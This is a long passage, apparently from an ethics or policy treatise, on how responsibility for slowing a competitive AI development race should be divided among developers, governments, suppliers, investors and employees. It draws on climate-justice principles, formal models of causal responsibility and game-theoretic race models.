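The duty can also arise before any harm has occurred. Kahn, in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, argues that people likely to contribute to structural injustice in future have precautionary duties to prevent that contribution. A well-funded company that plans to enter the AI race should therefore support common rules before it has a lead or large investments to protect.

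The duty to work for a treaty is the hardest for a developer to reject. Hobbes's worry that those who hold back alone become prey has little force here, because a company can propose a treaty while it continues to train models. It also doesn't have to wait until others are willing, since proposing a treaty is partly a way to find out whether they are. The main limits are cost and ability. A start-up with 20 staff can't organise an international inspectorate, but it can say publicly that it would accept one.

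A developer shouldn't deceive inspectors or knowingly release something seriously dangerous, whatever its rivals do. If it would lose its position in the race by pausing alone, it may sometimes wait for its rivals to pause too, but only if it would really pause with them and is working to make a joint pause possible.

### Signs of sincerity

Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, argues that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate with others. The obvious signal is to say "we would slow down if they would". But this offer is tested only if the others slow down, so a company that expects them not to can make it without intending to keep it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bluff that persuaded a rival to hold back would raise the bluffer's payoff from 1 to 4.

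An offer is useful evidence only if sincere developers are much more likely to make it than bluffers. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is sincere and will hold back, and a 50 per cent chance that B is bluffing and will race. If 95 per cent of sincere developers and 90 per cent of bluffers would make a vague offer, hearing one from B raises A's confidence that B is sincere only to about 51 per cent. If 90 per cent of sincere developers but only 10 per cent of bluffers would open their laboratories to inspectors, seeing B do so raises A's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent, which is above the 80 per cent threshold in the assurance game.

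An offer should be public, because private assurances leave a developer free to tell its rivals one thing and its investors another. On Regan's account, cooperation is also safer when A knows both that B is willing and that B knows A has heard the offer. A public statement helps because everyone can see it. It also lets people outside the industry object to the terms.

A developer's offer to slow down should specify what the developer will do, for how long, and which rivals must do the same. "We will not begin training a larger model before June if these three companies promise the same by March" gives the three companies something to accept or refuse, while "We would support a global slowdown under the right conditions" commits a company to very little. An offer whose condition could never be met, such as a promise from every company on earth, amounts to a refusal. One of Hobbes's laws of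 nature is that people making peace shouldn't reserve for themselves any right they would deny to the rest. By the same principle, a leading developer shouldn't propose a limit set just above its own latest model.

Others must be able to check whether the developer is keeping its word. Hobbes thinks any reasonable suspicion voids an agreement when there is no common power to enforce it, so an agreement that nobody can check is unlikely to last. He also observes that no one is a fit judge in his own cause. A developer that inspects itself, or chooses and pays the inspector without outside control, leaves its rivals with much the same doubts.

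Finally, developers should face a penalty for breaking their promises. Hobbes writes that promises get their strength from "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture" rather than from their own nature. Each developer could deposit something worth 2 points and lose it if it races while the other holds back. Like the 2-point penalty in the opening section, this would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A developer that keeps its promise loses nothing, so the deposit burdens a sincere company much less than a bluffer. The terms should return the deposit if the rival races first, so that a company that defends itself doesn't lose twice.

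Companies can show their sincerity in stages. In both payoff tables, a developer that holds back while its rival races loses 4 points. If the two could hold back in ten equal stages, each checking on the other before continuing, a developer betrayed at any one stage would lose about 0.4 points. This makes it easier to begin when there is little trust, although it works badly if the danger or the prize depends on a single step.

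A sincere developer may still fail to give these signs. A small company may be unable to afford a deposit that a large one would hardly notice. A laboratory might refuse to admit inspectors for fear that one of them will steal its model. The fear is reasonable, but a developer that wanted an agreement would suggest another way for them to check, such as letting them work only on its own machines, under guard.

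## How duties differ between race leaders, followers and governments

If everyone in a technology race has some duty to change its terms, those duties must differ, because the parties have different powers. A government can pass a law that slows every developer in the country, a chip maker can refuse a sale, and a junior engineer can do neither. Writers on climate change and global poverty have argued for decades about how to divide a shared burden between unequal parties. Most appeal to some mix of how much each party contributed to the problem, how much it benefits from it, how able it is to deal with it, and what role it holds.

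### Contribution, benefit, capacity and role

The best-known formula for dividing responsibility comes from climate diplomacy. Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities". It cites the pressure that developed societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. These are separate grounds, because wealth and pollution need not go together. A report by the Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) added another ground, a country's opportunity to reduce its emissions.

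In *Global environment and international inequality*, the philosopher Henry Shue defends three principles of fairness. The first is that anyone who has gained an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent should take on extra burdens, at least large enough to cancel the advantage. Shue considers the objection that early factory owners could not have known about global warming. He agrees that it would be wrong to punish them, but thinks they are still responsible for the damage, because saying "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" treats the other person as a servant.

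Shue's second principle is that those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Suppose one person earns $9,000 a year and another earns $900, of which she needs $750 to survive. If each gives up a third, the first still has $6,000, but the second is left with $600, which is too little to live on. Shue's third principle is that when there is more than enough for all, everyone should have a guaranteed minimum, and nobody below it should have to make sacrifices for a common project. This guarantee protects people and doesn't extend to companies, so a start-up that can't afford the tests its product needs has no right to stay in business.

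Critics argue that the second principle gives people less reason to get ahead, because those who are ahead must contribute at a higher rate. Shue answers that people need some incentive, but rarely the largest possible one. In a technology race, a weaker incentive may even be an advantage, because a large reward for being first is part of what makes the race dangerous. However, a company whose duties grew with its lead would have a reason to hide how capable its models were, so inspectors would have to check.

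In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), David Miller asks more generally who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Miller calls it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it, and concludes that we must hold some person or group responsible for relieving it. His later work lists six connections that can identify who is responsible, and Collins (2016) also describes them in *Distributing states' duties*. Five of them match the connections Gunnemyr identified between participants and an injustice, namely cause, blame, benefit, capacity and ties to the victims. The sixth is having brought the situation about through one's own agency, perhaps without being at fault. Dzah reads Miller as giving all six equal weight.

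*The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) quotes Miller's example of a drowning person and a strong swimmer who is terrified of the rescue. Miller thinks that judging capacity means weighing how effective a rescuer would be against how much the rescue would burden them. Ballivian replies that the burden is irrelevant to capacity. If two people could each save a child, and one is in a swimsuit while the other would ruin her work clothes, he thinks they have equally strong obligations. He is probably right if only one of them is on the beach, but if both are there, it seems reasonable to send the one in the swimsuit. For a race, it helps to consider effectiveness when deciding who could slow it, and burden when deciding how much we can ask of them.

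Role is harder to apply, because a participant's existing job may be part of the problem. *Responsibility & Global Labor Justice* (Young, 2004) describes a clothing retailer whose spokeswoman issues statements of concern about sweatshops, whose lawyer checks the contracts and whose sales clerk flatters the customers. They all do their jobs well, but the sweatshops continue, and nobody has the job of protecting workers who try to form a union. An AI company may likewise employ people to train models, test them and reassure the public, but nobody to work out how it and its rivals could slow down together, and it could start by creating that job.

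### Young's four parameters

Young herself offered something closer to a checklist than a formula. In a talk summarised in the Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), she named four parameters to help people decide where to put their energy, since nobody can work on every injustice:

- **Power** is the capacity to influence the process that does the harm.
- **Privilege** is what someone gains from that process. Young thinks the privileged owe more because they have resources and can adapt to change without serious hardship, whether or not they are to blame.
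- **Interest** is what someone stands to gain from change. Victims usually have the most.
- **Collective ability** is access to groups that can organise people, such as unions, universities and churches.

Power, privilege and an interest in change do not always go together. A student who buys a sweatshop shirt has privilege but little power, while the workers who made it have a strong interest in change but little power or privilege. Powerful people often prefer things as they are, so Young thinks those with less power should press them to act.

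Her list leaves out contribution because she assumes that everyone it applies to contributes. The table adds contribution and applies all the grounds to eight typical participants in an AI race.

| Participant | Contribution and privilege | Power | Interest and collective ability | What it should do first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Sets the pace and profits from being first | Can delay the most capable models | Shares the danger; can call its rivals to talks | Spend its lead on safety and say when it would slow down |
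| Close follower | Puts pressure on the leader and profits by catching up | Can give the leader more time | Gains from a rule that also binds the leader | Match the leader's precautions and offer not to exploit a pause |
| Developer of open models | Helps many others to catch up; gains users and influence | Can withhold a model but can't recall it | Has a community of users and researchers | Settle safety questions before release |
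| Government that hosts leaders | Funds and buys AI; gains tax revenue and military power | Can bind every developer on its territory | Must protect its citizens; can sign treaties | Pass common rules and negotiate abroad |
| Government trying to catch up | Little so far, but more if it invests | Can join the race or stay out | Bears the danger; can bargain jointly with similar states | Ask for access and a say before it builds |
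| Chip and cloud suppliers | Equip all sides and profit whoever wins | Can attach conditions to sales | May lose sales in a slowdown; few enough to organise | Record large sales and help inspectors to check them |
| Investors | Pay for speed and share the profits | Large ones can set terms | Can combine their votes | Stop rewarding early release |
| Employees | Build the models for high pay | Have little power alone | Share the danger and know what happens inside | Organise, and refuse to hide problems |

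Climate principles need one adjustment to fit technology races. Carbon dioxide from old factories is still warming the planet, so a country's past emissions are a good guide to its part in the present danger. In a technology race, most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. A participant's next actions therefore matter more than its record, though the record is still relevant to blame and to who should pay.

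### The leader's dilemma

A leading developer is in the best position to set an example, but its progress also gives everyone else a reason to hurry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "real tension" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks careful companies can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy their safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this approach works better for the leader, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

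Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be without the company. To see what that would take, suppose four developers each carry an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 7.8 per cent. A fifth, more careful developer joins them with a risk of 1 per cent and becomes the leader.

| Effect on the four rivals | Risk of each rival | Total risk with the new leader |
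|---|---|---|
| They copy its safety practices | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| They copy just enough to offset the leader's own risk | 1.75% | 7.8% |
| They don't change | 2% | 8.7% |
| They hurry to keep up | 2.2% | 9.4% |

The new leader therefore has to be safer than its rivals and also make them safer by more than its speed makes them careless. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. But he is judging his own company, and stories about recruits don't measure how much faster its rivals have moved because of it. The rivals' records would be better evidence, since they could show whether those companies added a test or brought a release forward after Anthropic acted. Amodei also says that the Race to the Top works to some extent for companies that aren't leading, so his argument supports being near the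 frontier more than it supports being first.

A lead gives a developer time to work on safety. Suppose the leader could finish a dangerous kind of system in January and its closest rival could finish one in July. The leader can spend up to six months making its system safe and still finish first. If it spends those months starting on an even more capable system instead, its lead hasn't made anyone safer. The leader could also lose some of that time by demonstrating its system in January. If the demonstration persuades investors to give the rival more money, the rival might finish in May.

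A race leader should use much of its lead time for safety work, publish methods that rivals can copy, and avoid advertising its capabilities more than it needs to. It should also say in advance how it will use that time, because otherwise it could justify any speed by claiming that it needs the lead to be safe.

### Close followers and open models

The follower in this example decides how long the leader can wait. If the follower adds three months of testing, its finishing date moves from July to October, which gives the leader three more months as well. Followers rarely get credit for this because the public mostly watches whoever is ahead.

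A follower might object that the leader could waste the extra time. The follower can address this with a conditional offer, such as "we will wait until October if inspectors can confirm that you are spending the time on safety". It can also copy the leader's published safety methods more cheaply than the leader developed them, so it has a weak excuse for lower standards. A developer in fifth place has less influence on the leader's schedule, and its main duties are to run its own tests and support common rules.

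Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, need a different rule. They may never lead the race, but each release can help other followers catch up faster. Open models can also bring large benefits, by letting outside researchers study AI and giving people in poorer countries access without depending on a foreign company. But a company that sells access to its model through the internet can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, while nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have copied. Because the developer can do little to prevent harm after release, most of its duty falls before release. It should test the model assuming that some users will remove the safeguards, and should not release it if the result would be seriously dangerous.

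### What only governments can do

A developer can bind itself and try to persuade others, but only a government can bind every competitor on its territory, including any that would refuse to sign a voluntary agreement.

Governments can also remove a legal obstacle to safety agreements between developers. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production, because such agreements tend to harm customers. Two developers who agreed to delay their models might break the law even if safety were their only aim. A government could exempt genuine safety agreements, supervise the talks, or require the delay by law, which would make an agreement between the companies unnecessary.

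Amodei's three-step plan divides the work along similar lines. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of development together, and the United States would seek agreement with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but no company could carry out the other two alone. Amodei has since outlined a law that would include speed limits to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. A company can reasonably propose such a law, but legislators shouldn't let it write the terms, because it would also have to obey them.

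A government that hosts leading AI developers often takes part in the race itself. It may subsidise data centres, buy AI for its army and urge its companies to beat a foreign rival. It can then hardly claim that the companies alone are responsible for the pace. A government's fear of a rival state is a better excuse for not stopping its developers than for failing to inspect them, because inspection need not slow them much.

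Some duties are the same for every state. Under the Rio Declaration, all states, rich or poor, must immediately tell other states about disasters that could suddenly harm those states' environment. A state that learns a dangerous AI system has escaped on its territory should also warn other states immediately. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China, which would make such warnings easier.

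A government trying to catch up has contributed less than the leaders, and its people may have gained little from AI so far. The Rio Declaration recognises a right to development, and Moellendorf (2020) argues that this right is a reason to base each state's share of climate work on its ability to pay. Shue compares asking a poor state to help with rich states' pollution to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and mend someone else's roof. The comparison is weaker for AI, because a loss of control could kill people in every country. A poor state could still fairly ask for something in return for staying out of the race, such as access to medical AI and a vote on the limits.

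A follower has no right to build whatever it likes. In an essay in *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (Mary Robinson Foundation – Climate Justice, 2015), Shue criticises both rich states that deny responsibility for past emissions and states that claim a right to develop however they please. He thinks both are trying to keep the benefits of growth while passing the burdens on to others.

### Suppliers, investors and employees

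Chip makers and cloud companies resemble big clothing retailers, which Young thinks are large enough that it is sensible to expect their leaders to take responsibility for conditions elsewhere in the supply chain. Unless they also run a laboratory, chip makers and cloud companies don't train the most dangerous models themselves, but they know who is buying enough computing power to do so. A supplier that refuses a customer may lose the sale to another supplier. Keeping records and helping inspectors would cost it much less and make an agreement between developers easier to check.

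Investors have the most power before they invest. A fund that leads a large investment could ask for a say over safety spending, while someone with a small pension holding may not know that they own part of an AI company. A fund with shares in several rivals has an unusual reason to want them to agree to stop racing, because it loses less than a company does when that company falls behind. The fund must not use its position to fix prices, so any request it makes about safety should be public.

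Young thinks people who try to disconnect from an injustice rarely end their responsibility for it, because they remain involved in other ways. An investor who quietly sells to someone less scrupulous has achieved little, and the same is often true of an engineer who resigns without telling anyone why. Employees have little individual power but a lot of collective ability, because they know each other and the company would struggle to replace many of them at once. A senior researcher with savings and a public reputation can fairly be expected to take more risk than a new recruit whose visa depends on the job.

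### Whether each can point to another

If duties differ, each party may find a reason to wait for another. The leader can say it would slow down if the follower did, the follower can say the leader sets the pace, and both can say only a law would work. The government can then blame a foreign rival. Each claim may be partly true, but together they could result in nobody acting.

Specific duties make failures easier to see than a single duty shared by everyone. Young writes that the work of changing institutions is "everyone's task and no one's in particular", and people can neglect a task like that without anybody noticing. If duties are assigned beforehand, it is easier to notice that a government failed to exempt safety talks or that a supplier kept no records. Specific duties also make it easier to meet Miller's demand that we hold some particular person or group responsible.

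Duties should be divided so that each participant has at least one that doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The leader can publish its tests this month, the follower can make its offer, and the government can begin drafting a law. Young also reports Robert Goodin's view that when others neglect their tasks, a person may have to compensate from their own position. If no government convenes talks, for example, a developer could ask a university to host them, with lawyers present. The developer shouldn't be blamed for not passing a law, since it has no power to do so.

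### Whether limits freeze followers in place

A leader that proposes a limit may be trying to keep its lead. Climate negotiators know this problem as "grandfathering", which means giving countries emission rights based on their past emissions. In *Climate Change and Ethics*, Hayward reports the objection that this would entrench existing inequalities and lock poorer countries into underdevelopment. The best defence of grandfathering is the pragmatic one that it is better than no agreement if big polluters will accept nothing else.

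Some limits work differently. Suppose we could score AI capability, and a leader had 100 points, a follower 80 and a newcomer 60. Without restraints, each would gain 20 points a year.

| Rule for one year | Leader | Follower | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Everyone goes at half speed | 110 | 90 | 70 |
| Nobody may pass 110 | 110 | 100 | 80 |

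The last two rules hold the most capable model to the same level. Going at half speed preserves the leader's 20-point lead, while the ceiling cuts it to 10 and doesn't slow the others in the first year. The leader can reasonably worry that the ceiling would leave it less time to respond if the follower later broke the agreement. Good inspection would reduce that worry. A leader that will accept only rules that preserve its lead should have to explain why inspection isn't enough.

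Companies and countries also have different complaints about being held back. A company has no right to reach the frontier, and its customers can often buy a similar model elsewhere. A country that must rely on a foreign company's AI for its hospitals and army has reason to fear domination. That fear would make it hard for China to accept Amodei's plan, which combines safety talks with American export controls meant to limit China's access to advanced chips. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That argument may justify the controls, but they leave China with less to gain from an agreement. The United States might have to offer something else, such as an equal say in setting the limits.

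### When the principles conflict

In Shue's climate case, all three principles imply that rich industrial states should bear the initial costs. Contribution, benefit and capacity often coincide in a leading developer too, but sometimes the participant most able to reduce the danger contributed least to it.

It seems better to assign the work by capacity, and the bill by contribution and benefit, than to add up Miller's six connections with equal weight. We might use the total to identify who is most responsible overall, but not to decide who should do what. Suppose only one cloud company, which has never trained a model, can monitor large training runs. Monitoring would cost $500 million a year, and three developers use 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the computing power involved. The cloud company should do the monitoring, and the developers should pay $300 million, $150 million and $50 million.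 Similarly, if someone pushes a child into deep water, the best swimmer should rescue the child, and the person who pushed the child should pay for the swimmer's ruined clothes.

If the developers refuse to pay, the cloud company should still start monitoring if it can afford to, and recover the money later rather than delay while arguing about the cost. But if monitoring would bankrupt the company, the monitoring would soon stop anyway, so the government should pay for it or compel the developers to.

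Money can't settle every conflict. Suppose the developer with the largest computers joined the race late, took great care and has released nothing dangerous. Pausing this developer's work would slow the frontier most, but the developer might never regain its position. The others could promise not to overtake it during the pause, and a government could enforce the promise. Without such protection, the developer could fairly refuse a long pause.

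The company that contributed most to a harm may be able to do almost nothing about it. For example, a small company might release an open model that does great damage, then go bankrupt. Caney argues that a modified ability-to-pay principle can supplement the polluter-pays principle, which would help in such cases. The government should deal with the damage first because it has the means, and then recover what it can from the investors who profited from the release.

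## Formal models of responsibility for joint outcomes

When several participants neglected their duties before a disaster, someone has to work out which of them are responsible for the harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define responsibility precisely enough to calculate the answer. Their definitions often give different answers, even for a very simple race.

Suppose that developers A, B and C each decide whether to race or be careful. If at least two of them race, there will be a disaster. Otherwise there will be no harm. All three know this. (How fast rivals choose to go is a separate question, which other models address.)

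### When a third racer clears the other two

Counterfactual responsibility formalizes the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In the simplest version, a developer is responsible for the disaster if it would have prevented the disaster by being careful, given what the others did.

If companies A and B race while C is careful, A and B are both responsible, because either could have prevented the disaster by being careful. But if all three race, A's caution would have made no difference, since B and C would still have raced. The same is true of B and C, so nobody is responsible. This is a responsibility void, and it is strange because more companies acted wrongly than in the first case. Two racing companies could escape responsibility by persuading a third to join them.

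One way to fill the responsibility void is to hold groups responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes the usual approach, which assigns responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Here, any two of the three developers could have prevented it by both being careful. This fits the view that each developer had a duty to seek an agreement with the others. But there are three such pairs, and within each pair, each member can blame the other for not proposing an agreement first.

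### Degrees of responsibility and of blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, treat responsibility as a matter of degree. An agent that helped cause an outcome is responsible to degree 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on what that agent does. Suppose there are three developers, and harm occurs if at least two of them race. If only A and B race, *k* is 0 for each of them, and each is responsible to degree 1. If all three race, one other developer would have to be careful before A's choice mattered, so *k* is 1. The same holds for the other two, so each is responsible to degree 1/2.

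The measure was developed with elections in mind. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining vote for the winner became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

These degrees add up to 2 when two developers race and to 1.5 when all three do, so they aren't shares of a fixed total, and the measure avoids the equal shares that Parfit rejected. But each developer's degree falls as more of them race. If ten developers raced and two would have been enough, each would have a degree of 1/9. It is hard to believe that the first two deserve so much less blame because eight others joined in. The number is more plausible as a measure of how close each developer came to being decisive.

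Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as an agent's expected degree of responsibility given what it knows. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, illustrates the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of whom knows who has it. The one who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

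We can apply this to a developer that races without knowing what its two rivals will do. Let *p* be the probability, in its judgement, that each rival will race, independently of the other. If exactly one does, its degree of responsibility will be 1. If both do, it will be 1/2, and if neither does there will be no disaster. Its degree of blame is therefore

2*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²/2 = 2*p* − 1.5*p*².

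| Probability that each rival races | Degree of blame for racing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.63 |
| 67% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

On this definition, "everyone else was racing anyway" is a partial excuse, since a developer that is certain of it is less to blame than one that thinks it fairly likely. A developer that thinks its rivals will almost certainly be careful receives little blame, even if it made no effort to find out. To prevent that, we could calculate blame from what the developer should have believed.

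The results also depend on what the model allows people to do. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both back the winner. If the large voter can split its votes, the small voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a 500–500 split would make the single vote decisive. If the large voter must cast all its votes together, the single vote could never be decisive, so the small voter has no responsibility. A start-up racing alongside a much larger company could similarly look half responsible or not responsible, depending on whether the model lets the larger company slow down partially.

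### Anyone who was part of a sufficient set

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use a broader test of causation, which legal theorists call the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). An act is a cause of a harm if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that act.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives an example in which three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although two could have managed it. Each walker helped to cause the rescue, because each belongs to a pair that was strong enough to lift the trunk but would not have been without that walker. Similarly, when all three developers race, A helps to cause the disaster because A and B's racing is enough to produce it, but B's alone would not be. The same reasoning applies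 to B and C, so all three are causes and there is no responsibility void.

Braham and van Hees argue that causing a harm isn't enough to make an agent responsible for it. The agent must also have chosen autonomously and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They define this opportunity in terms of "avoidance potential", which is roughly how often an action would keep the agent from being a cause of the harm, across the things the others might feasibly do. If B and C could each race or be careful, racing makes A a cause of the harm in three of the four combinations of their choices, and being careful makes it a cause in none. A should therefore have been careful, if it was reasonable to ask that of it.

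This remains true even if A is certain that both rivals will race. In a case much like Parfit's two gunmen, Braham and van Hees hold a sniper responsible for a death he could not have prevented, because he could have avoided being a cause of it. Likewise, a developer that could not have prevented the disaster could have avoided contributing to it.

Competitive pressure affects what it is reasonable to ask of a developer. Braham and van Hees think that a driver who hands his car to an armed carjacker isn't responsible for the robbery the carjacker then uses it to commit, because the driver might have been killed if he had refused. If losing its position were an equally good reason for a developer, and all three developers faced that loss, none of them would be responsible and the responsibility void would return. The mathematics can't determine whether losing customers is enough like losing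 one's life, but the earlier arguments about what competition excuses suggest that it usually isn't.

The causal test has problems of its own. Suppose one assassin poisons a victim, and a second has decided to shoot only if the first does not. If we apply the test to their strategies, both assassins count as causes of the death, although the second never fired. In the same way, a start-up that planned to race only if another developer dropped out could count as a cause of the disaster. Braham and van Hees reply that in such cases we should apply the test to what people actually did. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the test also fails in some other cases, and adds a requirement that a different action would not have caused the outcome by the same route. The three racers would still count as causes, because being careful would not have caused the disaster by any route.

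Some responsibility voids remain. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends go to different ones. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had a choice that made it less likely. Developers could similarly fail to coordinate if each adopted a different safety standard in the hope of matching the others, though the excuse would be weak if they could have talked first.

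Braham and van Hees also prove that if there are at least three possible outcomes and nobody can dictate the result, a procedure that never leaves a void must sometimes make people responsible for different features of the same outcome, which they call fragmentation. For example, after a disaster in which a thief stole a model and nobody could shut it down, one developer might be responsible for the theft and another for the failed shutdown. An inquiry would then have to decide which was worse. Braham and van Hees would accept that difficulty to avoid voids, which seems right, because a hard comparison between two developers at fault is better than having nobody to hold to account.

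### Deciding in turn

Many computer scientists use a stricter definition of counterfactual responsibility, under which an agent is responsible only if it could have guaranteed no harm, whatever the others did. If the three developers decide at the same time, none is ever responsible under this definition, even when only two race. A can be careful, but it can't guarantee that B and C won't both race.

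More developers become responsible if they decide in turn and each knows what the earlier ones did. Suppose A decides first, then B, then C. The last column of the table shows who could have guaranteed that, if a disaster happened, someone would be responsible for it.

| Who races | Who could have guaranteed safety | Who could have prevented the void |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | B and C | No void |
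| A and C | C | No void |
| A and B | Nobody | A and B |
| All three | Nobody | A and B |

If A and B race, A could not have guaranteed safety, because B and C might both have raced anyway. B could not have guaranteed it either, because A had already raced and C still might. C could not have prevented the harm, because A and B had both raced before its turn.

The last column shows what Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. Their everyday example is a conference paper that goes unreviewed. If the organisers assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible, but if they assigned it to nobody, the chair is second-order responsible. In the race, A could have been careful, and any disaster would then have been the fault of both B and C. B could also have been careful, which would have left the decision to C.

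There can also be a void at the second order, which leads to third-order responsibility, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that this process ends. If *n* agents each decide once, in turn and knowing the earlier decisions, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than *n*.

Higher-order responsibility supports the earlier conclusion that companies that set the pace have a weaker excuse than those that follow. But it assigns too little responsibility to the last developer, C. When all three race, C isn't responsible at any order, although it raced knowing that the others had. By the NESS test, C is as much a cause as A and B. Higher-order responsibility is therefore a useful addition to that test but a poor replacement for it.

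Deciding in a fixed order doesn't always help. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses American states in which a prisoner on death row can get clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have guaranteed his survival, whichever decided first. In the race, deciding in turn does reduce the number of voids, but only if developers know what their rivals have done, which is a reason to require them to disclose decisions they would rather keep secret.

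### When responsibility has to be shared

If B and C race after A has been careful, both are responsible and each may blame the other. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, ask whether a decision procedure can ensure that no two agents are ever responsible for the same outcome. Their theorem covers procedures in which agents act in turn, all agents know the earlier moves, and nothing happens by chance. It uses the strict definition, under which an agent is responsible if it could at some point have guaranteed a different outcome.

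Under those conditions, two agents can avoid sharing responsibility only if one of them is a dictator, able from the start to force any possible outcome. With more than two agents, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which every course of events reaches a point where a single agent can choose any of the possible outcomes. To be sure of never sharing responsibility, three developers would have to give someone that power, perhaps by letting a regulator decide for all of them.

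Responsibility can be shared even when one agent is a dictator. Naumov and Tao treat the United States Congress as a single agent, ignoring the difficulty of getting enough votes. In their model, Congress is a dictator over legislation because it can reject a bill or override the president's veto. If the president vetoes a good bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's defeat.

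The theorem doesn't apply to simultaneous decisions. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids shared responsibility without a dictator. But with three voters, this is only because none of them can guarantee the result, so nobody is ever responsible. The same is true of the three developers if they decide simultaneously. It would be a mistake to choose that arrangement in order to prevent them from blaming each other.

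### Giving two agents the power to prevent a harm

Shared responsibility can also be a safeguard. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), Mohsen and Naumov look for procedures that make at least *k* agents responsible for every harmful outcome, again in the strict sense that each could have prevented it. If *k* is 2, one careless or malicious agent can't cause the harm alone, because another agent could always have prevented it.

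They prove that if a procedure achieves this with many agents, some division of the same decisions among just *k* agents achieves it too. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division or showing that none exists.

The three developers can't achieve even *k* = 1 by themselves, since there is a void whenever A and B race. Suppose two inspectors make the decisions instead. The first decides whether each developer may race, until one does, and the second decides from then on. The first could prevent a disaster by never letting anyone race, and the second by never letting a second developer race. Both would therefore be responsible for any disaster. No arrangement could make three agents responsible every time, because two bad decisions are enough to cause a disaster.

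The inspectors need the power to decide whether a release goes ahead. An evaluator inside a laboratory who can only write reports can't guarantee that a dangerous release won't happen, and so isn't responsible for the release on this definition. Developers would probably resist giving outsiders more power than that. A government could require them to, but it should then choose inspectors who don't answer to the same person, since one corrupt superior could otherwise control both inspectors.

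### Choosing a definition

Suppose again that A, B and C all race, in that order. Nobody is responsible for the disaster on the strict counterfactual definition, but A and B are second-order responsible. All three are responsible on Braham and van Hees's account if they could reasonably have been careful. Mohsen and Naumov describe another definition, "seeing to it", on which the responsible agent is whoever removed the last chance of a safe outcome, which would be B alone.

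No theorem can establish which answer is morally right, so researchers usually test a definition against cases in which they think they already know who is responsible. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021), which concerns climate action, compares four formulas this way. Most people would say that C's decision to race doesn't absolve A and B of blame, which is a good reason to reject the simplest counterfactual definition as an account of blame. That definition can still be useful for prevention. If two developers are racing, a campaigner needs to persuade only one to stop, but if all three are racing, she needs to persuade two.

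The answer also depends on where the model begins and whom it includes. Braham and van Hees point out that a committee member who voted against a bad decision may seem blameless if we look only at the vote, but she may be responsible if the committee could never have met without her agreement to join. Similarly, a model that begins after the companies have entered the race leaves out their decision to enter. If we add a government that could have stopped all three developers, there would never be a void in the example, because the government could have prevented every disaster.

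## Game-theoretic models of technology races

A developer that blames competition for its speed claims that anyone in its position would have gone as fast. Game-theoretic models of races help test this claim by showing when a purely self-interested developer would hold back and, when it wouldn't, who could change the outcome.

### Trading safety for speed

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and gives up part of it to make its system safer. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less it gave up for safety, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every team gets a payoff of zero in a disaster.

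Suppose that capability and safety both run from 0 to 1, and that the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Two teams care only about winning, and one is 0.3 ahead in capability. The leader can set its safety at 0.3 but no higher, because above that level a rival with zero safety would overtake it. The chance of disaster is therefore 70 per cent.

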